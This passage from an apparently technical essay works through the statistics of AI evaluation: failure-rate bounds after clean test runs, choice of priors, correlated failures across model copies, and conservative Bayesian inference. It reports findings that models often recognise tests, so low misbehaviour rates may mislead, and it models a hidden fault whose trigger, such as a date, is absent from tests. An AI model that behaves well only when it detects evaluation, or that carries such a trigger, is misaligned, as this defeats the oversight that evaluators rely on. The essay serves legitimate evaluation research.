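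A model's written reasoning gives more direct evidence. In the same study, statements that it was in a test appeared in GPT-5.2's reasoning in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, depending on the group of alignment tests, and in 0.018% of real conversations. Apollo found such statements in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's runs at very high reasoning effort and 50.6% at maximum effort. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

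According to Mowshowitz's summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and performed similarly on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, and therefore takes similar scores as a sign that alignment has worsened. That is possible, but the scores would also be similar if the model behaved as before and its awareness had no effect, so the scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

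A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose a model recognises a share w of its test runs and never fails those. In the other test runs, and in deployment, it fails with probability θ. The chance of n clean test runs is then

( 1 − (1 − w)θ )ⁿ

so the upper limit on θ is the ordinary limit divided by 1 − w.

| Share of test runs that the model recognises | 95% upper limit on the deployed failure rate after 1,000 clean runs |
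|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% |
| 50.6% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 99% | 30% |
| 100% | No limit |

Apollo's 50.6% includes only runs in which the model's reasoning mentioned a test. Mowshowitz describes GPT-6 Astra as aware "silently" as well, so the whole share may be higher. The loss would be modest if the share were 50.6%, but the evaluator doesn't know w, and the limit changes most when w is close to 100%.

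One remedy is to analyse only runs that show no sign the model is aware of being tested. OpenAI did this after simulating 54,218 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness 9.6% of the time in the simulations, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. GPT-6 Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol over all the tasks, and about 57% fewer on tasks where neither model's reasoning showed awareness. This supports the comparison between the two models, but it is weaker support for the absolute rate of serious flags, because the remaining tasks may be the ones that looked least like tests, and a model can be aware without writing it down.

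Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. UK AISI notes that GPT-6 Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated. If the model attacks outside targets only when it correctly concludes that they are not real, the test overstates the danger. Evaluators therefore cannot correct for awareness by raising every observed failure rate.

More runs of a recognisable test do not help predict how deployed copies will behave, because the model recognises the test in most of them, and recognised and unrecognised runs are at best partially exchangeable. The evaluator needs tests that look more like real use, or data from deployment.

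### What 1,000 clean runs show

Suppose the evaluator has dealt with these problems and judges deployed runs exchangeable with the test runs. The model has passed all 1,000 runs of its test. If its latent rate is θ, the chance of this record is (1 − θ)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%

This is the 95% upper limit, calculated the same way as the earlier limit of 1.5% after 200 passes. After n clean runs, the limit is about 3/n when n is large.

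At 0.3%, a service that handles 100,000 requests would see about 300 failures. A customer may therefore ask how likely it is that the next N runs will all pass. With a uniform prior, the answer is the average of (1 − θ)ᴺ over the updated distribution:

∫₀¹ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁺ᴺ dθ / ∫₀¹ (1 − θ)ⁿ dθ = (n + 1) / (n + N + 1)

For n = 1,000 and N = 100,000, this is 1,001/101,001, or about 1%, so the evaluator should be almost certain that the model will fail at least once.

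Now suppose the evaluator gives a probability of one half to a latent rate of exactly zero and spreads the other half uniformly. A clean test has probability 1 if the rate is zero and an average probability of 1/1,001 under the uniform part. After the test, the probability of a zero rate is

½ / ( ½ + ½ × 1/1,001 ) = 1,001/1,002

or about 99.9%. The chance of 100,000 more passes is also about 99.9%.

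The next table adds the earlier prior for rare failures and the Jeffreys prior, a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to one half. The Jeffreys prior leads to the formula that Williams and colleagues use to estimate the rate of misbehaviours they never observed.

| Prior | Chance of no failure in the next 100,000 runs |
|---|---|
| Uniform (a = 1, b = 1) | 1.0% |
| Rare failures (a = 1, b = 99) | 1.1% |
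| Jeffreys (a = ½, b = ½) | 10% |
| Half on zero, half uniform | 99.9% |

The prior for rare failures makes almost no difference here, even though it begins with a 1% chance of failure instead of 50%. The result depends on how much weight a prior gives to failure rates far below one in 1,000.

### Why the record cannot settle the forecast

The same 1,000 runs led to forecasts of 1% and 99.9% because very different low rates fit a clean test almost equally well.

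| Latent rate | Chance of 1,000 clean test runs | Chance of 100,000 clean deployed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.0% | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 0.005% |

The clean test favours a zero failure rate over a rate of 1 in 100,000 by a factor of only 1.01, so an evaluator who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should think them almost equally likely after it. But over the next 100,000 runs, the higher rate would produce one failure on average rather than none.

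The uniform prior gives a probability of only 1 in 100,000 to rates below 1 in 100,000. The clean test multiplies that probability by about 1,000, to about 1%. The pessimistic forecast therefore comes mostly from the low probability the prior gives to very low rates, just as the optimistic one comes from the probability initially given to a rate of zero. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 clean runs, three times as many as in the deployment.

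Evidence for a very low rate has to come from somewhere other than the count. A language model that samples at a temperature above zero and does not remove unlikely tokens gives every token a positive probability, so if any permitted answer counts as a failure, the latent rate is above zero. That rate could still be too low to matter, and putting half the prior weight on rates below one in a billion would give almost the same forecast as putting half on zero. A rate of exactly zero is more plausible when something outside the model prevents the failure, such as a file system that rejects every delete command. An evaluator can check this by inspecting the file system's permissions.

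Large simulations can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues describe a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including. They suggest sampling dangerous situations more heavily and then correcting for the bias, but this cannot find failures that only new tools or features would cause.

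### Copies that fail together

A company may run thousands of copies of a model at once, or have one copy check the work of another. Even if the copies are exchangeable, their failures need not be independent, since de Finetti's theorem allows positive covariance between them.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model's weights carry a fault. With the fault, every copy fails 90% of the time, independently of the others. Without it, no copy fails. One copy fails with probability

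0.01 × 0.9 = 0.9%

and two copies both fail with probability

0.01 × 0.9² = 0.81%

If the copies were independent, both would fail with probability 0.009², or 0.0081%. The true probability is a hundred times higher, so adding a second copy that takes over whenever the first fails would reduce the overall failure probability only from 0.9% to 0.81%. The probability that five copies would all fail is 0.59%.

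The average failure rate does not show whether copies fail independently or share a fault. With 1,000 copies run once each, the expected number of failures is 9 in both cases. Independent copies would usually produce between 3 and 15 failures. Copies with the shared fault would produce none with 99% probability and about 900 with 1% probability.

Ordinary testing would reveal a fault this severe if the tests triggered it. Three clean runs would lower its probability from 1% to about 1 in 100,000. The fault is dangerous only if its trigger, such as a certain date or phrase, is missing from the tests. In that case, clean tests leave its probability at 1%, and a date would trigger the fault in every copy at once.

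### Shared weights and shared hard inputs

Copies can also fail together when the weights have no such hidden fault, because some inputs are harder than others. Let θᵢ be a model's latent rate on item i, and suppose two copies fail independently once the item is fixed. On a randomly chosen item, the chance that both fail is

E[θᵢ²] = (E[θᵢ])² + V

where V is the between-item variance. If the observed rates in design B were the true ones, two copies would both fail a random scenario with probability (1² + 0.2²)/40, or 2.6%. Squaring the 3% average gives 0.09%.

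For two different models with rates θᵢ and ηᵢ, the formula becomes

E[θᵢηᵢ] = E[θᵢ] × E[ηᵢ] + Cov(θᵢ, ηᵢ)

The covariance is high if both models tend to fail on the same items. If the models have equal average rates, V minus the covariance is the part of the joint failure that comes from sharing weights, and the covariance is the part that remains after a change of model.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested the effect of changing the model. Their main experiment, published in August, covered 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another, and fixed rules decided whether each agent had succeeded. When both agents used the same Mistral model, both failed on 90.0% of the missions on which at least one failed, and the correlation between their failures was 0.916. These two figures imply that each agent failed on a little under 40% of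 missions. Independent agents with that failure rate would have failed together on about a quarter of the missions on which at least one failed.

Giving the second agent a different model weakened the link in all six comparisons, across three arrangements of agents. This is good evidence that shared weights matter, because the researchers changed the model instead of comparing existing systems. Choosing the second model from another company made no significant further difference, so buying from two vendors is not enough to justify treating agents as independent.

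The 90% figure does not isolate the effect of shared weights. Both agents worked on the same mission, which may have been hard for any model. The second agent also worked from the first agent's output, so an early mistake could have caused the later one. Bhardwaj and colleagues report correlations from 0.58 to 0.92, so even the weakest was substantial. To separate the causes, an evaluator could have both models attempt each mission many times without a handoff and compare V with the covariance.

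Whether a positive correlation is harmful depends on what the system needs. Suppose two agents each fail 10% of the time and their failures have a correlation of 0.9. In the table, the chance that both fail is the product of their separate failure chances plus the covariance.

| | Independent | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 81% | 89.1% |
| Both fail | 1% | 9.1% |

The correlation helps if a task needs both agents to succeed, but it removes most of the protection a second agent would provide as a backup or reviewer.

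*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) gives clearer evidence about shared hard inputs. The study repeated a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-launch program and found that the programs often failed on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues gave the original specification to coding agents that used 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations of model and language, 48 produced a program that passed 200 screening cases. The researchers ran all 48 programs on the same million random inputs.

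On 429 of these inputs, at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at their observed rates, the expected number would have been 115.36. Failures overlapped across agents and languages, and many came from parts of the specification that were especially hard or ambiguous. Shared weights cannot explain overlaps between programs from different models, but similar training data might, since models that learned from the same material could misread a specification in the same way.

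The researchers also formed every group of three programs and let each group decide by majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for single programs to 130.99 for groups. If the programs had failed independently, the group average would have been about 0.3, because the 115.36 coincident failures expected under independence are spread over 1,128 pairs of programs and each group contains only three pairs.

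The groups averaged 130.99 failures, but 11,844 of the 17,296 had none. The other 5,452 averaged about 416, more than the average single program. Voting therefore helped a great deal in about two thirds of groups, but it was little use where at least two members shared a misunderstanding.

### Conservative inference from correlated tests

Correlation also affects what a clean test shows about a single copy. If passes tend to come in long runs, 1,000 of them are weaker evidence than 1,000 independent passes. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) addresses this problem together with the choice of a prior, for safety-critical software such as the systems in nuclear plants and self-driving cars.

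Their approach, conservative Bayesian inference, does not ask for a full prior. The evaluator states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, and then finds the prior that fits them and gives the least favourable result. For example, suppose an evaluator has confidence c that the latent rate is no higher than a target g, and needs to show that it is no higher than a looser limit b. If the runs are i.i.d. and n of them pass, the lowest confidence that the evaluator can have in the limit b is

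c(1 − g)ⁿ / ( c(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − b)ⁿ )

This comes from a prior with weight c exactly at g and the rest just above b. A clean test is least likely at g among the rates that meet the target, and most likely just above b among the unacceptable rates.

Suppose the target failure rate, g, is 0.01% and the limit, b, is 0.3%. An evaluator who starts out 50% confident that the model meets the target can be at least about 95% confident, after 1,000 clean runs, that its failure rate is within the limit. If the evaluator starts out 10% confident, that minimum is only 67%. The conclusion still depends on a prior belief, but the method shows exactly which one, so critics can ask for the evidence behind it.

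To allow for correlation, Salako and Zhao use a Markov chain with two unknown numbers. One is the overall failure probability x, and the other is the probability λ that a run fails if the previous run failed. The runs are independent if λ equals x, and failures cluster if λ is higher. The chance of n clean runs is

(1 − x) × ( 1 − x(1 − λ)/(1 − x) )ⁿ⁻¹

The busy service described earlier, with x = 10% and λ = 55%, has a 20% chance of passing 30 runs in a row, compared with 4% for independent runs with the same failure rate. In the extreme case of λ = 1, as in the earlier example of 200 runs from one seed, the chance of a clean test is 1 − x however long the test lasts.

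Salako and Zhao conclude that clean tests can eventually lower an assessor's confidence in a system unless the assessor starts with enough confidence. As a simplified example, suppose an evaluator is 99% sure that the runs are independent and each fail with probability 1 in 10,000. The evaluator assigns the remaining 1% to the possibility that the failure probability is 1% and all test runs share one result, perhaps because a cache returns the same answer every time.

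| Clean runs | Confidence that the runs are independent and fail once in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 98.9% |
| 10,000 | 97% |
| 50,000 | 40% |
| 100,000 | 0.5% |

A model that fails once in 10,000 independent runs should fail about five times in 50,000, so a perfect record over 50,000 runs is a sign that the runs were not separate trials. A single isolated failure would rule out that worse possibility and restore the evaluator's confidence. This fits Salako and Zhao's finding that a test with no failures can sometimes justify less confidence than a test with some.

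The result changes if the evaluator thinks the failure rate might be zero, since a flawless system would also pass every run. If the evaluator gave half the prior weight to a zero rate and still gave 1% to the shared result, confidence that the model was acceptable would never fall below 98%. But an evaluator would need a reason to believe in a zero rate, such as a file system that blocks deletion. The evaluator can check for the shared result directly, and at less cost, by confirming that seeds differ and caches are off before paying for 50,000 runs.
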